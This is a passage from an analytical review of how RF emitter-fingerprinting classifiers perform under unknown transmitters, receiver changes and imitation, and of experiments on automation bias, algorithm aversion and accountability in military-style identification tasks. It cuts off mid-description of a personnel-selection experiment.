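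The researchers' remedy was the ensemble, whose accuracy stayed almost constant as the noise changed. With enough training data, its mistakes were also spread more evenly over the radios. Two of the individual networks were still more accurate on single recordings with little noise. With the least training data, the ensemble also defaulted to radios 11, 17 and 54, which the researchers took as further evidence that its component networks shared the fault.

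### An unknown base station on two days

All 64 radios were in the training data. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, who work at the research centre of the defence company RTX, tested detectors on a transmitter missing from the training data. They used recordings from POWDER, a wireless test platform in Salt Lake City, where one fixed receiver had recorded four 4G base stations on two days. They trained a network on three of the stations and tested whether several detectors would flag the fourth as unknown.

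A common measure for such detectors is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one recording of a known station and one of the unknown station at random. Ignoring ties, the AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the unknown one the higher score, s, for unfamiliarity:

AUROC = P(s(unknown) > s(known))

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector more often than not gives a known station a higher novelty score than an unknown one.

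The AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi therefore also report the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of one group correctly. This rate is the share of the other group that the detector misclassifies.

The study compared three detectors that adjust the network's internal values before computing the energy score. ReAct has one adjustable setting, VRA has three and PLF has seven. The study tuned each detector twice, once with real recordings of the unknown station from the day that was not being tested, and once without any recordings of that station. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

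| Detector | How the settings were chosen | Tested on day 1 | Tested on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | With examples of the unknown station | 0.876 | 0.534 |
| ReAct | Without examples | 0.931 | 0.497 |
| VRA | With examples | 0.866 | 0.706 |
| VRA | Without examples | 0.950 | 0.696 |
| PLF | With examples | 0.450 | 0.757 |
| PLF | Without examples | 0.932 | 0.758 |

The best result, 0.950, came from VRA on the first day. On the second day, the same detector with the same settings reached only 0.696, and its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 57%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the unknown station's signals resembled those of the known stations more closely that day. Both ways of choosing the settings gave poor results on the second day, so better tuning would probably not have fixed the problem. An analyst could not tell from the scores whether the detector was having a good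 or bad day, because the researchers could compare the days only by knowing which station was transmitting.

The results are more encouraging for tuning a detector without any signals from unknown transmitters. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi treated each known station on each day as a separate category, which gave six categories. They withheld two at a time, trained a network on the other four, and chose the settings that best flagged the withheld two, averaging over six such splits. In tests on both days together, this method gave AUROCs of 0.858 to 0.907. The best detector given 30% of the unknown station's recordings reached 0.935, so the lack of examples reduced the AUROC fairly little.

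Tuning on real examples could even do harm. PLF, tuned on the unknown station's second day, scored 0.450 on the first day, worse than chance, probably because its seven settings had fitted the second day's peculiarities. A developer who reports having tested a system on "real unknown emitters" may therefore have made it worse at recognising the next unknown emitter.

With one unknown station and two days, nobody can say which day was typical.

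### Changing the receiver

A new transmitter is one kind of distribution shift. A known transmitter can also start to look different, and Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, give a model that makes the reasons clear. They write the received signal as

received signal = g(h(f(s)))

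Here s is the signal the transmitter was meant to send, f is the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, h is the effect of the path through the air, and g is the distortion from the receiver's hardware. The fingerprint is in f, but a network trained on one receiver's recordings may learn a mixture of f and g. If it does, replacing the receiver will make every known transmitter look slightly different to the network, because g has changed.

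*Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can occur when a classifier is used with a new receiver. The new receiver can lower the classifier's confidence in known devices, so that the system rejects them as unknown. Engineers may try to correct this by adapting the network until signals from the new receiver resemble those from the old one, but this can also make signals from unknown devices more like those from known ones, so that the system misidentifies them as known devices.

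The researchers used WiFi recordings of 114 transmitters and trained the classifier to recognise 37 of them. Most of the training data came from one receiver. A second receiver supplied 20 labelled training recordings of each of the 37, as well as the recordings used for the test. The researchers compared their own method, CRODA-ST, with five others they had adapted to the same task. The false-positive rate here is the share of unknown signals that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 90% of known ones.

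| Method | Known devices named correctly, new receiver | Unknown signals accepted, original receiver | Unknown signals accepted, new receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 76.6% | 25.7% | 75.8% |
| PCPD | 43.7% | 39.0% | 46.4% |
| FTAN | 88.7% | 14.6% | 29.8% |
| DANN with Weibull | 90.1% | 21.2% | 29.7% |
| MeDAE | 84.5% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| CRODA-ST | 90.9% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

All six methods accepted more unknown signals on the new receiver. CRODA-ST came closest to its earlier performance and accepted about half as many as the best alternative. DANN with Weibull named known devices almost as well as CRODA-ST but accepted more than six times as many unknown signals, a difference that a buyer would miss by comparing only the accuracy figures in the first column. Yao and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the open-set classification rate, in which a known signal counts as correct only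 if the system both accepts it and names it correctly. CRODA-ST scored 0.958 and MeDAE 0.931, where 1 is perfect.

The 4.7% comes from the pair of receivers that the researchers chose for their main comparison, and it was the lowest rate among the ten pairs they tried. Pairs in the middle of the range gave about 11%, and the two hardest gave 23.5% and 28.2%. Yao and colleagues report these figures and describe the hardest pairs as the present limit of their method. They also varied the mix of known and unknown transmitters. The mix in the main comparison again had the lowest rate, and the others ranged from 7.6% to 16.4%.

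The difference would matter a great deal in a busy strait, where most transmitters may be uncatalogued. Suppose 1,000 signals arrive, 100 from catalogued transmitters and 900 from others. A system that accepts 90 of the 100 will also accept about 42 of the 900 if its false-acceptance rate is 4.7%, and about 253 if the rate is 28.2%. An accepted signal then comes from a catalogued transmitter 68% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

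The researchers also set the 90% threshold with hindsight, using known test signals from the new receiver. In a second test, they fixed the threshold in advance from the old receiver's recordings, as an operator would have to do, aiming to keep 80% of known signals. CRODA-ST then accepted only 0.75% of unknown signals on the new receiver, but it rejected 25% of known ones instead of the intended 20%. The threshold was a softmax score of about 0.994, so the system would have rejected a signal with the coastal label's score of 0.96 as unknown.

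Whether 25% is tolerable depends on the use. At the coastal post, a rejected signal might only give the analyst more work. In a system that warned a crew of known threats, it could leave the crew without a warning.

Rejected signals can also be useful. *From Identification to Discovery* (Hazan, Paryanti and Shlezinger, 2026) describes a method that stores rejected signals, groups similar ones and registers each group as a new transmitter. (Paryanti works for the defence company Elbit Systems.) The method gives more weight to signals that are very different from those of any known device, because a signal just past the threshold may come from a known device that the system has wrongly rejected. An analyst could use these groups to follow a transmitter over several nights without knowing whose it is. However, if the system registers groups automatically, a familiar ship received through a replacement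 antenna could enter the catalogue as a new one. Unless somebody had checked the entry, later matches would then seem to confirm a second vessel that does not exist.

### More receivers, other paths and later days

Yao and colleagues gave their system 20 recordings of each known device made with the new receiver. Pan and colleagues gave theirs none, which is closer to what happens when a receiver fails and an operator plugs in a spare. They trained networks to identify six WiFi transmitters from recordings made by two to five receivers, then tested them on recordings from other receivers. Ordinary training gave accuracies of 59.5% to 77.2%, depending on the receivers used for training, while their method, which trains the network to separate the transmitter's traces from the receiver's, gave 68.7% to 80.8%.

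More varied training data helped about as much as the new method did. Ordinary training with one set of five receivers reached 77.2%, compared with 68.7% for the new method with two receivers. An older technique that tries to remove all traces of the receiver reached 67.6% with the same five, almost ten points below ordinary training. Such a technique can remove part of the emitter's fingerprint along with the receiver's traces, so a claim that a system "corrects for the receiver" is worth little without a test on a new receiver.

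Pan and colleagues also trained on one day and tested on three later days of the same month. Their method was right 64.9% to 82.2% of the time, compared with 60.1% to 72.5% for ordinary training. Accuracy on the later days was sometimes higher than on the first, so the passage of time alone reduced accuracy much less here than in Salt Lake City. The two tests measure different things, since every transmitter in this one was known. The radios also sat on a fixed indoor grid, where the signal path changed little.

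Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, varied only the signal's path. A signal may reach a receiver mostly in a straight line or mostly as scattered reflections, for instance from buildings, and they simulated four transmitters under different mixtures of the two. An ordinary network was right 91% of the time on average under a mixture similar to those in training, and 81% of the time under the most scattered mixture, which was outside the range of the training data. The new method estimates the amount of scattering from fluctuations in the signal's strength and adjusts for it, and its accuracy fell only from 94% to 89%.

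These improvements weaken any argument that treats the failures of one year's classifiers as permanent. Several of them also draw on physical knowledge of what distorts a signal, which gives some reason to expect them to work beyond the data used to test them. But even the better methods have error rates that would matter to an analyst, and the simulated signals were probably easier to classify than real ones, because the simulation's designers chose every distortion that could occur.

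### Deliberate imitation

A deliberate imitator would be a harder test than the unknown base station in Salt Lake City, which was not trying to pass for one of its neighbours. Such a test bears directly on whether a fingerprint can expose a decoy. Hiles and Ahmad consider hardware fingerprints difficult to spoof, but even a good result in a small test would leave room for doubt. Suppose that a system rejected 45 of 48 attempts at imitation. About 6% would have passed, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 17%. An opponent may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 6% chance of success, an opponent who made ten attempts would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once.

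Chen and colleagues also simulated an intruder, which their system had to distinguish from four legitimate transmitters. Under the most scattered conditions, with a fairly strong signal, their method flagged 96% of the intruder's signals, compared with 93% for a version without the adjustment for scattering. With a weak signal and an easier path, the rates were 81% and 44%. The researchers had used the training data to set a threshold meant to accept 95% of legitimate signals and reject 5%. Under the most scattered conditions, the new method rejected about 12% of legitimate signals and the other version about 16%. As with the change of receiver, the threshold set under the training conditions was wrong for the new ones.

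The simulated intruder was also fairly easy to distinguish from the legitimate transmitters. The simulated hardware flaws included an imbalance between two halves of the transmitter's circuit, which was about 5% for the intruder and about 1% or less for the legitimate transmitters. The test therefore shows how well the method detects an unfamiliar transmitter using a false identity, but provides little evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who has studied the fingerprint. An analyst who cites a fingerprint match as evidence against a decoy should know which kind of opponent the testers simulated.

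### Cooperative radios and secret results

These tests used cheap test radios, WiFi equipment, 4G base stations and simulations. Published tests rarely include military radars, and it is hard to predict how the figures would change for them. A powerful radar's signal may be well above the noise, which would make it easier to classify. But its operators may deliberately change its pulses or switch it on for only a few seconds, and there may be few recordings of it outside its own navy.

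The civilian transmitters were also cooperative, meaning that the researchers controlled them or had reliable records of which one was transmitting. The researchers could count mistakes only because they knew the right answers. An intelligence service often learns the right answer late or never, and the cases it does resolve may be the easy ones. Its records include a confirmed identity for a ship that a patrol vessel could approach and photograph, but not for one that stayed out of sight. An accuracy figure compiled from confirmed cases could therefore be too high even if every entry were correct.

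Some of the apparent agreement between studies has a similar weakness to the agreement between classifiers. Yao, Pan and Hazan and their colleagues all used WiSig, a collection of WiFi recordings from one indoor laboratory. Methods that do well on the same recordings may all depend on something peculiar to that laboratory. The simulated tests and the recordings from other kinds of radio provide some check on this, but much less than repeated trials at sea would.

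Armed forces generally keep the performance of their operational systems secret, since an opponent who knew when a classifier failed could exploit those failures. Even the recordings used in *Evaluation of Confusion Behaviors in SEI Models* are available only on request, and the sponsor must review them before they can be published separately. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether operational systems are much better than the published ones, or worse. But a commander with access to the secret results can ask whether the testers changed the receiver, whether they included transmitters missing from the training data, and how many known and unknown signals the system got wrong at the threshold it uses in operation.

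## Experiments on whether people follow machine identifications

At a post like the coastal one, where labels are only advice, a label can help or do harm only if the analyst accepts it. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that writers on the law and ethics of military AI often assume automation bias will prevail, but that few of them have evidence for it. Researchers have run several experiments with military or military-style tasks, and the results conflict.

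An experimenter can't distinguish either failure from good judgement without knowing whether the advice was right and what the person could have worked out without it. Some of these experiments used simpler measures, such as how often people changed their answer or approved a strike, and part of the conflict comes from treating these measures as equivalent.

### Friend or enemy at West Point

The experiment closest to the coastal analyst's task took place in May 2025 at West Point, the academy that trains many US Army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. The cadets checked the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds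 to answer and some features partly or completely hidden.

After each first answer, the cadet usually received advice from a supposed team member, described as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then keep or change the answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and trained for the task and others as still being tested. They randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right, so an "extensively tested" algorithm was no more likely to be right than one still being tested.

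The civilians in the comparison came from an earlier experiment with the same design, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024). In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

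The experiment's best measure of automation bias comes from the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave wrong advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and experience of AI, cadets changed their answer to match the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap. The paper's unadjusted rates, 3.9% for cadets (20 mistakes) and 9.0% for civilians (143 mistakes), are shares of all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right.

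The cadets' training, which includes courses on warfighting and on working with AI, may explain the difference, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the civilians in 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets also took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference, and Horowitz told a reporter that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026)).

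### Changed answers and "rejected" advice

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers and does not explain the difference. In its summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice and civilians in 23%, whereas its discussion gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Both sets count changes towards right and wrong advice alike, so neither measures automation bias, and the 8.3% and 18.2% above are better figures for that. In both sets, civilians changed their answers nearly twice as often as cadets.

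The reported rates of rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues put them at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The totals suggest that the test included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer, although the paper describes it as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted that answer. Cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four in nine of these, about 524, should have included algorithmic advice. The reported total is 516, so almost no rounds could have been excluded because the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

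If the total includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, most of the "rejections" were probably not rejections. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, would have had right advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections of it. Cadets would then have rejected right advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who did so well in practice. More likely, the cadet was usually right to begin with, the algorithm agreed, and the analysis counted the unchanged answer as a rejection. The researchers also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about following wrong advice but weak evidence about aversion to algorithms.

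A comparison with human advice would be a better test of aversion to algorithms, and the experiment offers one. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an algorithm and 6.1% after advice from a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did respond to the description of the adviser's testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the matched civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (All these figures belong to the lower set of rates.)

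Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to the evidence about an adviser. This is desirable in an analyst if the statement about testing is informative. In this experiment the statement was uninformative, and the cadets gave more weight to an adviser that was no better. The makers of the coastal classifier could also truthfully call it extensively tested, even if every test had used a different receiver from the one at the post.

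Horowitz and Kahn found that the full nine-country sample behaved a little differently from its younger, university-educated members. People in the full sample changed their answers most often for a well-tested human, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still being tested. The estimated chance of changing an answer after algorithmic advice also varied with knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this as aversion to algorithms among people who know nothing about AI and automation bias among those who know a little.

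The figures fit that account but do not establish it, because a changed answer may be a correction. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with the least AI background were right about half the time when they changed an answer after algorithmic advice, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them choose when to change their answers, as well as making them do so less often.

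### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

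In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot gave a different answer. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. Their first answers were right 72% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, but after a disagreement, accuracy fell to 54% and 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when it only displayed its answer in a text box, the version most like a classifier's label, people reversed their identification in 65% of disagreements.

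These percentages look far higher than West Point's partly because they count only disagreements. The adviser should disagree in half of all rounds, however good the participant is, because there are two possible answers and the advice is randomly right half the time. If hardly anyone changes an answer that the adviser supports, doubling the West Point rates gives a rough equivalent. By this estimate, cadets gave way in 13% to 28% of disagreements and civilians in 23% to 46%, depending on which of the two sets of rates is correct. The robot was still more persuasive, but the gap may be modest for civilians.

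It is also debatable whether the participants showed automation bias, in the sense of ignoring available evidence. Once the symbol had disappeared, they could check the robot's answer only against their memory, and their average confidence in their first answer was about 55%. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66% confident, and those who changed it about 50%. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and given that belief, it made sense to change their answer. The belief was wrong, but the experiment gave them no results that would have shown this.

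Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military identification and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. Their experiment shows how much a confident-seeming machine can influence someone who is unsure and has nothing else to consult. At the coastal post, an analyst who could see the label but not the pulse measurements would be in much the same position.

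### A replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky reached the opposite conclusion in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, which is software that gives information or recommendations to the person making the decision. In two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

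Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result deserves considerable weight because the sample is far larger than West Point's and consists of military personnel from a country whose forces use such systems. However, it measures only a preference for one source over another. An officer who approves fewer strikes when the identification comes from a machine than when it comes from a colleague may be undervaluing a good machine or correctly doubting a poor one. The officer might also be approving too many strikes from both sources.

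It is also unclear whether the explanations help officers recognise sound recommendations or only make the system more convincing. The abstract does report more thoughtful evaluation, but either effect could close the gap between machine and human. To separate the two, an experimenter needs to test whether explanations raise approval of right recommendations and lower approval of wrong ones, as good explanations should.

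The harm a mistake would cause can partly explain the effect of collateral damage, even if officers have no special dislike of machines. Suppose an officer believes a human report is 93% likely to be right and a machine's 88%. If a mistaken strike and a missed target were equally bad, the officer would need to be only 50% sure and would accept both reports. If a mistaken strike were ten times worse, the threshold would be about 91%, as in the jamming example, and the officer would accept only the human report. The same difference in confidence therefore changes the decision only in the second case.

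### Labels on a gunner's screen

In the West Point and robot experiments, people answered before they received advice. An Australian team, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested labels that were visible while people were deciding, as the coastal classifier's are. In their study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the trainee could shoot with a mouse click. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

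Neither the presence of the labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. They also note that they had warned everyone that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore the labels.

The trainees' own judgment was unreliable. In the clearer footage of one series, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that trainees made the correct decision more than nine times in ten when it was a rifle, but less than a third of the time when it was a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, which was the wrong decision. A correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes, so ignoring the labels had drawbacks as well as benefits.

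With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. In the same footage, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ranged from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by about half, relative to the average across clips with correct, incorrect and no labels. The result is good evidence that people don't always obey a label on a screen, but much weaker evidence that labels make no difference.

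Only one of these studies, a small German experiment, examined intelligence analysis, where people have more time and many sources. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants 50 news articles and asked them to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third of the articles were irrelevant but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". A randomly chosen group could use software that answered questions, summarised articles and highlighted names and places.

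Under time pressure, the group with the software produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. This group was no more confident in its sources than the other group. The software gave references to the original articles with its answers, and participants had to cite at least one source for each of their own answers. The software was not a classifier like the coastal one, which offers nothing comparable to these references unless the post's designers let the analyst open the pulse measurements behind a label. The experiment also did not test what people do when a machine misidentifies something.

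### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | When the machine's output appeared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 civilians | After a first answer | Wrong advice followed 8% of the time by cadets, 18% by civilians |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people from a university, 423 online | After a first answer | Answer reversed in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
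| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | As information for a strike decision | Fewer strikes approved than on human information |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | During the video | No significant effect |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 30 people | While they worked | Better assessments under time pressure |

Much of the variation makes sense if people compare how good they think the machine is with how good they think they are. Let a be the chance that a person's first answer is right and b the chance that the machine's advice is right. If there are two possible answers and the two make mistakes independently, then when they disagree,

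odds that the person is right = a(1 − b) / [(1 − a)b]

The odds are below 1 whenever b is greater than a, so the person should change the answer if the machine is more accurate. Suppose participants in the aircraft task believed the algorithm was right 90% of the time. If the algorithm disagreed with them, a cadet with a practice score of 77% should think the first answer has a 27% chance of being right, and a civilian with a score of 52% should give it an 11% chance. Both should change their answers, but the civilian has a stronger reason to do so.

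People behaved roughly as if they were making this comparison. In the nine-country experiment, those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after algorithmic advice, while those who got every round right did so about 18% of the time. The drone operators deferred to the robot when they were unsure, and more readily if they thought it was intelligent. The Australian trainees could see the stranger, which would raise their estimate of a, and had heard that the labels might be wrong, which would lower their estimate of b. These patterns suggest that the same analyst could defer to a machine and distrust it in one night, and that neither tendency is a fixed trait of soldiers or civilians.

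People compare the machine's ability with their own, and the comparison goes wrong when they misjudge either. The drone operators overestimated the robot, and the trainees probably overestimated themselves when the stranger carried a camera. Teaching people to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the drone operators but might have harmed the trainees.

High stakes alone do not make people averse to machine advice. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and most still deferred to the robot. But participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. As in the Israeli experiment, people were more cautious when the machine's advice could lead to civilian deaths. People may therefore resist threat labels and all-clear labels to different degrees, even if the two are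 equally reliable.

The effect of time pressure is difficult to isolate. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after algorithmic advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined tighter conditions with better-hidden features. The drone operators saw each image for under a second but could then deliberate as long as they liked, so they lacked evidence more than time. An analyst with hours to spare but no camera or second receiver would also lack evidence.

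It probably also matters whether people see the machine's label before or after forming their own judgement. Someone who has already answered has their own judgement to defend, whereas the coastal analyst sees "fire-control radar" before looking at the pulses. The West Point and drone experiments may therefore understate how much a label influences an analyst who reads it first. The evidence for this is indirect. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think analytically reduced overtrust, and they suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the machine gives its recommendation. The post could try this with little effort by hiding the label until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, except when a warning has to reach a crew in seconds.

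### On watch at night

All these studies were short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Studies this short can reproduce what an officer sees on the screen, but they can't reproduce the months over which the officer learns how often the system is right.

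Older research suggests that experience with a reliable aid matters. Psychologists studied automation bias in people using aids simpler than today's classifiers, often in aviation. In a 2016 review of this work, which Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to keep checking a reliable aid, so they are less prepared for its rare mistakes. The aircraft experiments did not test this effect of experience, because they varied only what people read about the adviser, and its random advice gave them no chance to get used to a good one.

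An analyst at the coastal post could come to trust the classifier too little when it labels a signal "fire-control radar" and too much when it doesn't. The label is wrong about four times in five, so the analyst may start to dismiss it, even when it is right. But missed radars are so rare among the unlabelled signals that the analyst could go for months without a reason to doubt that the classifier had caught them all.

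The second failure is an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the West Point experiment could not detect such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In the aircraft and drone tasks, people also knew that every picture needed a decision, whereas a watchkeeper has to notice which of thousands of unremarkable signals needs one, perhaps during a night shift.

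Real analysts also have options that the experiments removed. The cadets had to answer "friendly" or "enemy", while the coastal analyst can report that the emitter is unknown, wait for another sweep of the antenna, or ask a colleague to look at the camera. This extra evidence could make analysts much better than the cadets at catching wrong labels, though a busy shift or an impatient commander could make them worse.

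The consequences were also simulated. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets received a small course credit for completing the survey, however well they did. Fear of a real mistake might make an analyst check more carefully, but it might also make the machine's label attractive as an excuse. Experiments that hold people accountable for their decisions can test part of these effects.

A commander could learn more by testing the watch itself. Supervisors could occasionally add recordings of known emitters to the analyst's queue, some labelled correctly, some labelled wrongly and some with no alert, and stop any resulting report before it reached the patrol vessel. Over several months, this would measure how often the post's analysts accepted wrong labels, dismissed right ones and overlooked emitters the classifier had missed. The analysts would have to know that such tests took place,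 which might make them more alert, and the supervisors would need a reliable way to tell planted signals from real ones.

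## Experiments on whether accountability makes people check

West Point cadets earned the same course credit whether they accepted or rejected wrong advice about an aircraft, but the coastal analyst has to explain mistakes to a superior. One might expect this to make the analyst check labels more carefully. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this idea by telling some people, but not others, that they will have to answer for their decisions. This reduced errors in some experiments and made little difference in others. Most participants were students, airline pilots or people playing personnel managers, so applying the results to intelligence analysts is an inference.

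### Students in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, illustrates the errors that accountability would have to prevent. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they followed a target with a joystick and watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a program that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the program missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. These students knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

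On average, students with the program missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the program was usually right. A remedy therefore has to get people to check the program while still using it.

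Accountability looked like a remedy for automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it on two groups of people in a simulated cockpit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Those who perceived themselves as accountable for their performance or accuracy were significantly less likely to show the bias. In another flight-simulation experiment (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also showed less automation bias, according to *Check the box!*, a later experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023). Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that they overlooked fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

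Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, used a task closer to the coastal analyst's. Fifty-two students performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The experiment had only about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability, so the result needs repeating.

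In the successful cockpit experiments, people were accountable for something that checking improves. An analyst who is accountable to superiors only for how quickly reports arrive has a good reason not to spend time checking the camera image.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots instead of students, using simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt more accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

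Feeling accountable may have made those pilots check. But a conscientious pilot would probably both check more and feel more accountable, and a pilot who had just caught the automation's mistakes might find it easier to claim responsibility for the flight. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not choose which pilots felt accountable. The 1996 result has a similar weakness if it also depends on how accountable people felt.

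The instruction may have failed because airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Skitka and colleagues noticed a related problem with students, who expect an experimenter to evaluate them even if nobody says so. The coastal analyst already answers to a commander, so reminding the analyst of this might also add little.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works with no authority figure in the room, as on a night watch. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half were told to expect an interview afterwards, and they shared more. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes an experiment of the same design, reports that they also took more time. Yet they did not feel significantly better prepared than the others to justify their decisions. Unlike with the pilots, the instruction seems to have changed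 what people did without measurably changing how accountable they felt. However, Wilkins had told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which may simply have made them try less hard. The game also measured whether people shared resources with a machine, which is different from checking its advice.

### A warning and a reminder

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to act as personnel managers. In each of two tasks, they chose five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that rated each one. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

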